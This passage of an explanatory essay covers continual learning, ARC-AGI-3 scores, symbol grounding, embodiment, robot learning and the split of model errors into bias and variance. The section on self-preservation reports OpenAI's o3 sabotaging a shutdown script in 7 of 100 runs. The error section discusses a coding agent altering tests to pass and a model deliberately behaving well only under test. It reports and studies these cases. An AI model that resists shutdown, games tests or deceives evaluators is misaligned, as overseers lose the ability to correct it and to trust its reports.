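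A model that learns a fact through fine-tuning may also be unable to use it in reverse. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented facts of the form "this person composed that piece". Given the person, the models could name the piece, but when asked who composed the piece, they did no better than if they had never been trained on it. Models have little trouble with the same reversal when the statement is in their input.

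Several recent methods reduce forgetting. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025) used a model in which each token uses only a few slots from a large memory table. To teach the model new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used unusually heavily. The model's score on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary fine-tuning that taught it the new facts equally well.

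To get more out of each text, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues trained a model to write its own study notes on a passage and then fine-tune itself on them (*Self-Adapting Language Models*, 2025). The model then correctly answered 47% of questions about the passage without seeing it, up from 33% before any study. Fine-tuning on the passage alone hardly helped. But as the model studied new passages, it got worse at answering questions about earlier ones.

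*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), by Shenfeld and colleagues, describes a way to make in-context learning last. A copy of the model with a worked example in its input acts as the teacher, and training adjusts the model's weights until it gives similar answers without the example. This caused much less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning. The method is a little like the hippocampus training the cortex, though engineers still choose what to teach and when. All of these experiments are far shorter than the years over which a nurse adds to what she knows.

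Chatbots that seem to remember their users usually rely on software that saves notes, such as "allergic to nuts", and adds the relevant ones to the input of later conversations. This works well for facts if the software finds the right note. It works less well for skills that people normally improve by practising, because the model's weights don't change.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3, the set of game-like puzzles on which GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores, tests whether a player can work out an unfamiliar task. According to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and the player can press a few keys or click on a square. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers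 left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go".

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If the human benchmark for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model scores (h/a)² for that level, up to 115%. Taking twice as many actions as the benchmark scores 25%, and taking five times as many, roughly where the testers stop the game, scores 4%. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count for more, and in a five-level game the fifth counts five times as much as the first. A model that completes only the first four can't score more than 66.7%, however efficiently it plays.

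The human benchmark is less demanding than the claim that humans solve 100% of the games might suggest. The foundation could accept a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it completed every level. The benchmark for each level is roughly the median result among only the people who finished it, so a score of 100% means playing about as efficiently as a typical successful person.

At the launch in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which keeps only the model's own notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier work stays available. With the adapter, ARC Prize recorded scores of 98.6% at the same reasoning setting and 99.9% at a lower one. With reasoning switched off, the model scored 96.7% with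 the adapter and 35.2% on the Standard harness.

The weights were the same in both setups, so the difference probably came more from how well the model could retain what it had worked out than from its ability to work out the rules. This also makes 99.9% the wrong figure to compare with other models' Standard scores. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, had compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

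With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models could finish the games. The games in this test are not public, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the solutions. The result is good evidence that an LLM can learn the rules of a new, self-contained game from about as little play as a person needs.

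Some of the rise since March could come from practice on similar games rather than a better general ability to learn, and it is hard to say how much. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that such practice had raised scores on the two earlier versions of the test, and reports that Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' number code for colours without having been given it. The foundation made the private games unlike the public ones to limit the benefit of practice, but a score can't show what a model trained on.

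The launch score may also have understated how well models could reason about rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) recreated five of the public games as text puzzles, as closely as their spatial logic allowed. On these, people needed a median of 23 steps per level and Google's Gemini needed 24, which suggests that seeing and handling the grid was part of the difficulty. The foundation disagrees. It points to a variant of one public game on which Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% when researchers gave it a hand-built strategy without changing the grid's format. But a strategy may also tell a model what to look for, so that result doesn't rule out a problem with perception.

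The score counts only actions in the game, so a model can do any amount of computing between moves. The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, or about $475 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed.

ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra has human-level general intelligence, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, unlike with a foreign ticket machine that sometimes rejects a good coin.

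## What a body contributes

GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games by trying things, much as a toddler works out a toy, but it did so without a body. Embodiment means having a body whose senses and actions are coupled to the world and shape what the learner learns. People who think AI systems need bodies often conflate three claims: that understanding requires a body, that a body makes learning more efficient, and that a body gives a learner something to lose. Any of these could be true without the others.

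### Can words get their meaning from other words?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from nothing but a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese. Looking up one string of characters leads only to more strings. This illustrates what he called the symbol grounding problem, which is how a system's symbols can mean something to the system itself and not only to the people who read its output. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), his target was the rule-following AI of the time, and he hoped that combining it with neural networks would solve the problem. He doesn't think LLMs have solved it, and in *Language writ large* he maintains that they completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the link between words and things that comes from sensing and acting. He suggests that constraints inherent in language may produce some of their apparent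 coherence.

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) made a similar case against language models with a story about an octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and eventually starts impersonating one of the islanders. Its small talk is convincing. But when the other islander sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can only offer vague praise because it doesn't know what a coconut is, and when she asks how to fend off a bear with sticks, it can't help her.

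Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to convey by it, which normally concerns something outside language. Training text contains only the expressions, so they argue that a model cannot learn the relation from it. This conclusion follows closely from the definition, and critics mostly attack the definition. But Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on text would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. In their example, an octopus that has learned language only by intercepting two people's messages is asked for help against a bear. When they gave GPT-2 the same request, it produced the reply "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give usable advice, so the example no longer supports the prediction. However, they have also processed far more text about bears than the octopus could get from two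 people's messages.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that a word's meaning comes largely from how its concept relates to others. A postage stamp could be made of glass, too small to see, or entirely electronic, and it would still be a stamp because someone pays for it to have a letter delivered. A model can learn from text how stamps, payment, letters and delivery are related. People's concepts produced the text, so it contains evidence of these relations, just as the moon's movements contain evidence of gravity. Piantadosi and Hill grant that the octopus lacks part of the meaning of "coconut", such as what one looks like, but argue that it has some of it.

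In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) goes further and asks whether a being that had never had any senses could think at all. He sees no reason why it couldn't judge that one plus one is two, or prove that there are infinitely many primes. Some concepts, such as red, probably do consist partly of sensory experience, but the being would be unable to think only if all concepts did, and he finds little support for that. If the being could also read and write, it could think about Barack Obama much as people think about anyone they have only read about. It could not fully grasp "red" or "painful", and arguably not "walking" either. Chalmers relies on what we can coherently imagine, describes his case as an overview rather than a decisive argument, and does not claim that LLMs actually think.

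Researchers in the field were just as divided. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense. But Chalmers, like Piantadosi and Hill, expects a learner without senses to have particular trouble with words for sights, sounds and movements, and this expectation can be tested.

### What people born blind know about colour

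John Locke supposed that a blind person who heard that marigolds are yellow might take yellow for a texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults cards naming 30 animals, in Braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. The researchers then used a correlation to compare how often each group put the same two animals together. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

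The results for blind and sighted people correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made consistent piles of white, pink or grey animals, while blind people agreed little about colour even with one another.

Colour was also the feature that sighted people described most consistently in words. If blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer appearance from the kind of animal, for example by giving a bat the skin of a mammal and the shape of a bird. This doesn't work for colour, since animals as different as swans and polar bears are both white. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) analysed film subtitles and replied that sighted people's ordinary language is little help in learning the colours of animals. People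 may seldom mention an animal's colour in conversation, even if they can easily name it.

Blind people understand colour better than the sorting task suggests. The National Eye Institute (2021) reported that, in a later study by the same laboratory, blind people knew that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. Individual blind people's answers correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a reference group of 40 sighted people, compared with 0.72 for the other 19 sighted people. Blind participants often reasoned from an object's purpose. One explained that fairy-tale books are for children, and that colours grab a child's attention.

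A text-only version of GPT-4 did the same task, and its answers correlated at 0.50 with those of each group. It explained its answer about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen", which describes the experience of the people who wrote its training text better than its own. It is also unclear how much of its knowledge came from text, because other researchers say GPT-4 was trained on images too.

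These studies count against the idea that understanding requires any one sense. They can't show that understanding is possible without a body, because blind people can touch, hear, move and feel hunger. Chalmers knows of nobody who has lived from birth with no working senses, and he doubts that such a person would learn to think. LLMs are a closer test of that case than blind people are.

### Words for smelling and kicking

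Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared how people and four models rated about 4,442 words. The human ratings came from two existing surveys, with 829 and 3,500 participants. Seven of the 18 scales covered properties not directly about the senses or the body, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is. Six measured how strongly people experience what the word refers to through a given sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions of a given body part, such as the hands or feet.

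For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the bodily scales. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and bodily comparisons without a shortfall. Its gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on scales related to vision, which fits the researchers' view that training on images helped. But Google's Gemini had also trained on images and fell short in every sensory and bodily comparison, so images can't be the whole explanation.

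Those models are now old, and later work suggests that the gap is partly due to training. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?*, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and bodily ratings. The correlation between the model's and people's patterns of similarity among English words rose from 0.192 to 0.724. The model had gained no senses, though the ratings it learned from came from people with bodies. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings raised the English correlation to 0.577. Fine-tuning in a question-and-answer format helped much less, so the model may have learned mainly how to produce ratings.

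More recent models still differ from people in what they mention unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to list four things that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The models gave more verbal associations than people do, and fewer feelings and inner states. The best model's pattern of answers correlated with people's at about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Larger models did no better. When asked to rate the nouns on scales such as emotion and touch, however, the best model reached about 0.76, against an estimated 0.89 for people. This suggests that the models contain much of the information but don't include it in their lists as people would.

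Text alone seems to give a patchy picture of sensation and movement, but the evidence is against the broader claim that understanding requires a body. A model can also agree with people about words without having the related skill. For example, it can correctly rate "scissors" as something people use with their hands and still be unable to cut along a line.

### Learning by acting

A learner that can act can choose its own evidence. Suppose one of eight unlabelled fuses controls the kitchen lights. Someone who can switch fuses off can find it in three tests by switching off four of the eight, then two of the four remaining candidates, then one of the last two. Someone who can only wait for the fuses to blow one after another, in random order, will need to see between four and five failures on average, and possibly seven. Acting also separates causes from coincidences. If a lamp and a radio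 always come on together, watching them won't show whether the lamp controls the radio, but unplugging the lamp will.

Neither advantage strictly requires a body, since an LLM can also choose its evidence by running a program to see what happens. A body lets a learner test physical questions too, such as whether a floor is slippery. The network trained on video from one child's head camera could learn only from what the child had chosen to look at.

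An experiment on kittens seemed to show that vision depends on acting. In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a striped drum. One kitten in each pair walked around while a system of bars moved the other along in a small gondola, so the two saw much the same things. The kittens that walked learned to put out their paws as a surface came near and to avoid an apparent drop under glass, but the kittens that were carried did not.

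The experiment used only ten pairs of kittens, and the passive kittens recovered after two days of moving freely in the light. Richard Walk later found that kittens raised in the dark could learn to judge depth while held still if they had toy cars to watch. The passive kittens may have done poorly because they had no reason to pay attention, rather than because they weren't moving themselves.

Learning to walk requires a great deal of movement. For *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (2012), Karen Adolph and colleagues filmed infants aged 12 to 19 months at play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, which the researchers projected to about 14,000 steps and 100 falls a day. Toddlers therefore learn to walk from thousands of examples. Their bodies make these examples easy to get, because they practise while going after toys and nobody has to collect the data.

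What a baby learns may also be tied to one way of moving. In an earlier study, Adolph found that babies who had learned to avoid steep slopes while crawling went over the edge when they began to walk. They had to learn again which slopes were safe.

### Robots in unfamiliar places

Training examples for robots are hard to collect because a person usually has to steer the robot through each demonstration, whereas the internet supplies text and video in bulk. Engineers therefore train robot models on images, video or language first, then on a smaller amount of robot data. In 2025, Meta described V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported that robot arms using the model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts, in laboratories that were not in its training data.

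When robots learn by imitation, the variety of the demonstrations matters more than their number. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), Fanqi Lin and colleagues collected more than 40,000 demonstrations and ran over 15,000 tests on real robots. Performance in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of different places and objects in the training data. Once each place or object had enough demonstrations, adding more hardly helped. For two tasks, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for about 90% success in new places with new objects. *Robot Utility Models* (2024) also reported an average success rate of 90% in unfamiliar places, on five tasks such as opening drawers and picking up napkins. That rate includes retries, which another AI model triggered after checking the result.

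Each of those systems was trained for a single task. A general-purpose robot is harder to build. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that learned from about 400 hours of mobile robots doing household tasks, along with much more data from other robots and the web. A toddler who is active for six hours a day gets 400 hours of activity in about two months. π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had not been trained in, though it did not always succeed. Roboticists at the University of Pennsylvania tested a version of the company's earlier model, π0, in their own laboratory. Across more than 300 trials, it got a little over 40% of the way through a task on average.

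These tests date from 2024 and 2025, so their results are best read as a minimum for what robots can do in late 2026. The 96% success rate is newer, but it comes from Mercedes-Benz production lines rather than homes.

The robot results support the claim that bodily experience makes physical skills easier to learn, since a few dozen hours of such experience made a million hours of video usable for controlling an arm. But a robot can learn from the experience of another robot or a human operator instead of relying only on its own, and engineers can copy a skill to every robot of the same design. Robots can also practise in simulation, where falls do no damage, though good results there may not carry over to the real world.

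### Something to lose

Unlike a toddler who falls, a chatbot that gives bad advice risks no harm to itself. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio think this is a weakness of current AI. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), they proposed machines that regulate their own condition, modeled on homeostasis, the process that keeps an animal's temperature, blood sugar and other variables within the range it needs to survive. Such a robot would have a soft, easily damaged body full of sensors, and it would act to keep itself in working order. Signals about its condition would work as feelings do in animals, giving it a reason to care how its actions turn out. Man and Damasio wanted the machine to have self-preservation as an overarching goal.

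We have a mathematical reason to expect some caution from such a machine. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a model in which an agent's discomfort depends on how far its internal state is from an ideal value, and its reward is the reduction in discomfort. Suppose a robot's ideal battery level is 10, its current level is 8, and discomfort is the square of the difference, so it is now 4. Gaining one unit would lower discomfort by 3, to 1, while losing one would raise it by 5, to 9. The robot should therefore refuse to bet one unit on a coin toss.

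Need can also lead an agent to take risks. If the robot will shut down for good unless it reaches 10 by nightfall, a risky route that might get it there is better than a safe one that won't. In 1980 Thomas Caraco and colleagues reported this pattern in yellow-eyed juncos. These small birds preferred a steady supply of seeds when they had enough food and a variable one when they were running short. Researchers who later studied other animals have often failed to find this switch.

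There is little direct evidence that vulnerability improves an AI system. Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested a small version of the idea in *Need is All You Need* (2022), with networks that classified pictures of digits or clothes. How a network responded to each picture affected its own ability to learn. These networks adapted better than ordinary ones when the correct labels kept changing, which is useful evidence about adaptability but not about caution.

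Falling doesn't make infants especially careful either. Danyang Han and Karen Adolph examined 563 falls by 138 infants and found that the infants fussed after only 4% of them. They were playing again within seconds and did not avoid the objects they had fallen from. Han and Adolph suggest that being undeterred by small errors helps infants get enough practice. Having a body that can be hurt does not seem to stop infants from taking many risks, at least when the falls are short.

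Another difficulty is that the caution would protect the robot, not necessarily the people around it. A robot that values its own arm might drop a hot pan on someone to save the arm. Man and Damasio proposed adding empathy, so that people's suffering would feel bad to the machine too. That would help if it worked, but giving a machine empathy is a second unsolved problem, and the safety of the design depends on solving it.

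The main worry is that a machine built to preserve itself has a reason to resist being switched off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that almost any goal can give a machine this reason, since a robot told to fetch coffee can't do so once it is off. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told OpenAI's o3 model to allow itself to be shut down while it worked through some problems. The model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. It had no body to protect, and training that rewarded finishing tasks may explain the behaviour. In a self-regulating machine, self-preservation would be an intended goal instead of a side effect.

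Engineers can try to make machines cautious in other ways, such as penalising damage to people and property during training. *The Off-Switch Game*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a way that depends on the machine's uncertainty about what people want. Suppose a robot estimates that an action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner. Acting at once is worth 0 on average. Waiting for an owner who will allow the good action but switch the robot off before the bad one is worth 5, the average of +10 and 0. The robot then has a reason to leave the switch alone, even with no stake in its own survival. That reason disappears if the robot becomes certain that it is right, or if the owner's decisions are no better than chance.

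## Random and systematic error within one person or one model

The owner of a robot can correct its mistakes only if she notices them. If a mistake changes from one attempt to the next, she can notice it fairly easily by repeating the task, but if it comes back every time, the repeated result can seem correct. Two systems with the same accuracy may therefore need very different precautions.

### Splitting an error into two parts

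Statisticians usually square errors before averaging them, so that readings above the truth don't cancel readings below it. The average squared error then splits exactly in two:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average reading and the true value. Variance is the average squared distance of the readings from their own average. The average squared error equals the squared bias plus the variance, because the readings' deviations from their own average add up to zero.

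The bathroom scale that read 69.2, 70.9, 70.1, 69.5 and 70.3 for a 70-kilogram person has a bias of 0 and a variance of 0.36, so its error is 0.36. The scale that always showed 72 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its error is 4. A third scale that showed 2 kilograms more than the first each time would have both faults and an error of 4.36. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that is variance. It is 1 for the first scale, 0 for the second and about 0.08 for the third.

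Because bias is squared, two biases in the same direction increase the error more together than separately. Biases of 2 and 1 contribute 4 and 1 separately, for a total of 5, but together they contribute 9. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) applies this formula to people and LLMs estimating how a group would see a text. For example, men estimating how women view harassment may have heard too little from the women most sensitive to it, and may also start from their own higher threshold. Both biases make the estimate too low.

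Many answers are either right or wrong. If a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right one as 0, a system that gets a question wrong with probability w has an average error of w on that question, a bias² of w² and a variance of w(1 − w). Over a whole set of questions, error-incoherence is then the probability that a mistake will not recur when the system tries the same question again.

Suppose two systems each get 5% of 1,000 questions wrong. One always misses the same 50, so its error-incoherence is 0. The other has a 5% chance of missing any question on any attempt, so its error-incoherence is 0.95. If each system tries every question three times and we take the majority answer, the first still misses 50. The second misses a question only if at least two of its three attempts are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%, so it misses about seven questions.

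Voting helps only on questions that a system usually gets right. If it gets a question wrong 60% of the time, the majority vote of three independent answers is wrong about 65% of the time.

### Noise in human judgement

*Noise* (Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation in judgements that ought to agree. Level noise is variation between people's average judgements, as when one judge is generally harsher than another. Pattern noise is variation in how people react to particular cases, as when a lenient judge is unusually hard on tax fraud. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgements of the same case at different times, for instance because of tiredness.

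One of their examples is a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges set sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was 7.0 years, and the judges' sentences for a given case had a standard deviation of 3.4 years. Level noise and pattern noise were each 2.4 years. Their squares add, as with bias and variance, so the total is 3.4 years rather than 4.8. Each judge saw each case only once, so the study couldn't separate occasion noise from a judge's stable reactions.

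Occasion noise is the only type of noise that is random error within one person. A judge whose sentences are always two years too long adds to the noise of the court system, but a defendant who knows which judge he will face can predict the error.

Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) measured how much individual examiners' decisions varied in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*. They had 72 examiners each compare 25 pairs of prints that they had already compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated roughly 90% of their decisions that two prints matched or didn't match. They repeated none of their four false matches, but repeated 30% of the errors in which they had wrongly ruled out a match.

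That last figure implies an error-incoherence of about 0.7 for the missed matches. Examiners in the original study wrongly ruled out 7.5% of true matches, so if the misses had been purely random, far fewer than 30% would have recurred. The examiners' errors were therefore mostly random, with a substantial systematic part. However, most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", so an examiner who dropped a mistake did not necessarily find the right answer.

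People can reduce their random error by averaging their own answers to the same question, much as a user can average a model's answers. Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008), in *Measuring the Crowd Within*, asked people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked for a second guess either immediately or three weeks later. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than either alone. An immediate second guess helped about a tenth as much as another person's guess would have. A guess three weeks later helped about a third as much, presumably because people remembered less of their first answer.

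### Where people's variability comes from

Beck, Ma and colleagues (2012) argued in *Not Noisy, Just Wrong* that most of the variability in a person's decisions on complex tasks comes from the brain's approximations, not from the physical noise in its neurons. The brain can't calculate the best answer to a hard problem, so it approximates. Even an approximation with no randomness can give variable answers, because the evidence varies from one occasion to the next and a poor method magnifies that variation.

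For example, suppose someone judges a distance from two clues, one typically off by 1 metre and the other by 3. The best estimate gives the first clue nine times as much weight and is typically off by 0.95 metres. Someone who weights the clues equally is typically off by about 1.6 metres. The extra error comes from relying too much on the worse clue, not from noise added by the brain.

A person who gets the same evidence twice may give different answers. Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016) studied this in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*. People watched series of tilted striped patterns and judged which of two categories each series came from. The researchers separated errors in seeing the patterns, combining the evidence and choosing a response, partly by checking how consistently people answered when a series was repeated.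 Errors in combining the evidence caused most of the lost accuracy. About two-thirds of the loss from these errors came from random imprecision, and the rest from consistent departures from the best method.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. In the striped-pattern task, the best method is little more than adding up the evidence, so there is limited room for a bad approximation. Beck and colleagues were mainly concerned with harder problems, such as recognising objects, where nobody can yet write down the best method and so measure how far people fall short of it. The 2016 experiment does rule out the strong claim that people's reasoning is consistent once the evidence is fixed.

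### Why a model's answers vary

The most obvious source of variation in an LLM's answers is random token sampling. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but rounding differences on shared servers can still change an answer.

The user's wording can also change a model's answer. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested LLMs as judges that choose between two options. The locally run judges always took the highest-scoring token, so any change in their verdicts came from the changed text. A realistic amount of colloquial filler changed 12% of a Llama model's verdicts and about 2% of a GPT model's. Combining several kinds of clutter changed more verdicts in every judge, though newer or larger judges tended to be steadier.

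Whether a model's errors are random or systematic depends on what counts as the same task. A model at temperature zero, running on software that always adds numbers in the same order, gives the same answer every time it receives the same prompt. If only identical prompts count as the same task, all its errors are systematic. But a mistake that disappears when someone adds a stray word is very different from one that persists however the question is phrased. Testers who want to know how a model will behave with real users should therefore vary the wording as well as repeat the question.

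Long tasks add variation because small slips accumulate. An agent with a 1% chance of going wrong at each of 100 steps and no way to recover finishes correctly only 37% of the time. It may also go wrong at a different step on each attempt, so its failures look different. An agent that notices and repairs its slips can do much better.

### The Hot Mess of AI

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the split between bias and variance to examine how advanced AI systems will fail. A system that consistently pursued a goal its makers didn't intend would show bias, while one whose actions served no consistent goal would show variance.

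The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included two sets of multiple-choice questions, GPQA (advanced science) and MMLU (general knowledge). In SWE-bench, models fixed bugs in real software. Another set of questions covered matters such as whether the model would mind being disconnected.

The researchers collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the input and collected three answers with each set, so the variance includes the effect of changing the input. The main results for the Claude and OpenAI models used answers that gave a probability for every option, so a model could divide probability among the options instead of guessing one. The error is then the distance from the correct answer to the model's average probabilities,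 plus the average distance from those average probabilities to its individual answers. For software, the researchers recorded which tests each repair passed and used the ordinary squared-error formula. Other ways of measuring the multiple-choice errors gave similar patterns.

The clearest result was that every model had higher error-incoherence on questions where it wrote more reasoning. In software tasks, error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions. Questions that prompt more reasoning are usually harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. They split each question's attempts into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the longer one. In one extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt.

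Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, both random and systematic. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more systematic than those of small models. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose as size increased, though Hägele and colleagues call that trend noisy. On the hardest MMLU questions, it also tended to rise with size in the Gemma 3 family, but not in Llama 3.

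They also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million weights, to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Bias fell faster than variance with increasing network size. The researchers concluded that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to follow a long path reliably. But the networks ran at temperature zero from 4,096 different starting points, so the variance here is between starting points rather than between repeated attempts at one task.

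With 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question, averaging E answers divided the variance by E and left the bias unchanged, as the formula predicts. Suppose bias² is 0.04 and variance is 0.16. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.04 and the total error from 0.20 to 0.08. Averaging 16 brings the total to 0.05, and no number of answers can bring it below 0.04. Letting the models reason for longer also lowered error-incoherence slightly, except in Sonnet 4. An agent that acts in the world often can't use averaging, because some actions, such as deleting a customer's files, can't be undone and repeated.

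In their summary, Hägele and colleagues suggest that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. They give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Objections to the paper

The link between longer reasoning and inconsistency may come from the questions rather than the models. Some questions have one answer that a short argument can support and several others that only a long argument can make plausible. Short attempts at such a question will tend to agree and long ones will tend to differ, whether a person or a model does the reasoning. Comparing attempts at the same question doesn't remove this effect, because it comes from a property of the question. The correlation is still useful for deciding when to ask a model again, but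 it is weak evidence that reasoning for longer makes a model less coherent.

A ratio also doesn't measure the total amount of error. Suppose an old system fails 10% of the time with an error-incoherence of 0.2, and its replacement fails 1% of the time with an error-incoherence of 0.9. Variance has fallen from 2% to 0.9% and bias² from 8% to 0.1%. The new system is better in both respects, yet its error-incoherence is much higher. The ratio doesn't measure the harm an error does either. If the 0.1% from bias consists of always approving payments to one fraudulent account, it could cost more than all the random errors together. After criticism, the researchers reworded their summary to make clear that they were measuring only the make-up of errors.

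Bias also doesn't reliably indicate a wrong goal. A model that always names Sydney as the capital of Australia is systematically wrong out of ignorance, without pursuing any goal. The smallest networks in the bowl experiment had a large bias because they were too weak for the task, so the fall in bias as networks grew is little evidence of whether larger systems acquire the goals their makers intend. Variable behaviour can serve a consistent goal. A footballer who takes penalties to the left and right at random is harder to stop than one who always shoots left.

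The tasks leave out deliberate deception. A model that behaved well in tests and badly afterwards would have a systematic fault, and the formula would count it as bias if someone measured the model while it was behaving badly. A test that the model passed on purpose would record no error. The answers to the questions about disconnection don't fill this gap, since they show what a model says it would do rather than what it does. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined correct answer, which limits what it can reveal about hidden objectives.

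The researchers add a caveat that matters even if their results hold for much stronger models. Part of bias comes from the difference between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and part from the difference between that objective and what the designers wanted. For example, a coding agent rewarded for passing tests might learn to alter the tests, and better training would make it do this more reliably. The researchers worry that where designers specify the objective badly, this second part would come to dominate as the other errors shrink. They didn't think it was important in their own tasks, which had clear correct answers, so their evidence of inconsistent failure comes from tasks where the most worrying kind of consistent failure was unlikely.

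### Mistakes that come back

The models in that study date from 2025. In October 2026, Shi, Gan and Jiang (*From Seeing to Reporting*) tested newer models that accept images as well as text. They found many errors that repeat from one call (a single request to a model) to the next. In one test, a model saw a screenshot and an instruction and had to give the point to click. The table shows how often the models missed on about 200 such tasks.

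| Model | One click | Vote of three clicks | Second click on an enlarged part of the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 11.1% | 10.5% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20.4% | 20.9% | 11.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35.5% | 35.0% | 12.5% |

Taking three votes made almost no difference, though it would have removed most of the misses if they had been independent random slips. Enlarging the area around the first click gave the model new evidence and helped a lot, except with GPT-6.1, where the improvement could be due to chance. Comparing two clicks by the same model was a poor way to detect misses. When the first click had missed, the two disagreed noticeably in only 17% of cases for GPT-6.1, compared with 27% for Gemini and 36% for Sonnet.

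Shi and colleagues explain this by giving each object in an image its own probability of being found. If that probability is q, the chance of missing the object in K independent calls is (1 − q) to the power K. If an image contains 100 objects, each with a 90% chance of being found, one call misses ten on average, and three calls together miss an average of one object in a thousand. If the model instead always finds the same 90 objects and never finds the other ten, it misses those ten however many calls are made.

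Real models fall between these extremes. When GPT-6.1 missed a target, another attempt hit it 18% of the time, and a further attempt hit only 7.5% of the targets still missed. The rate would have stayed the same if all the missed targets had been equally hard. It fell because the model hit the easier ones first, leaving targets that it hardly ever hits.

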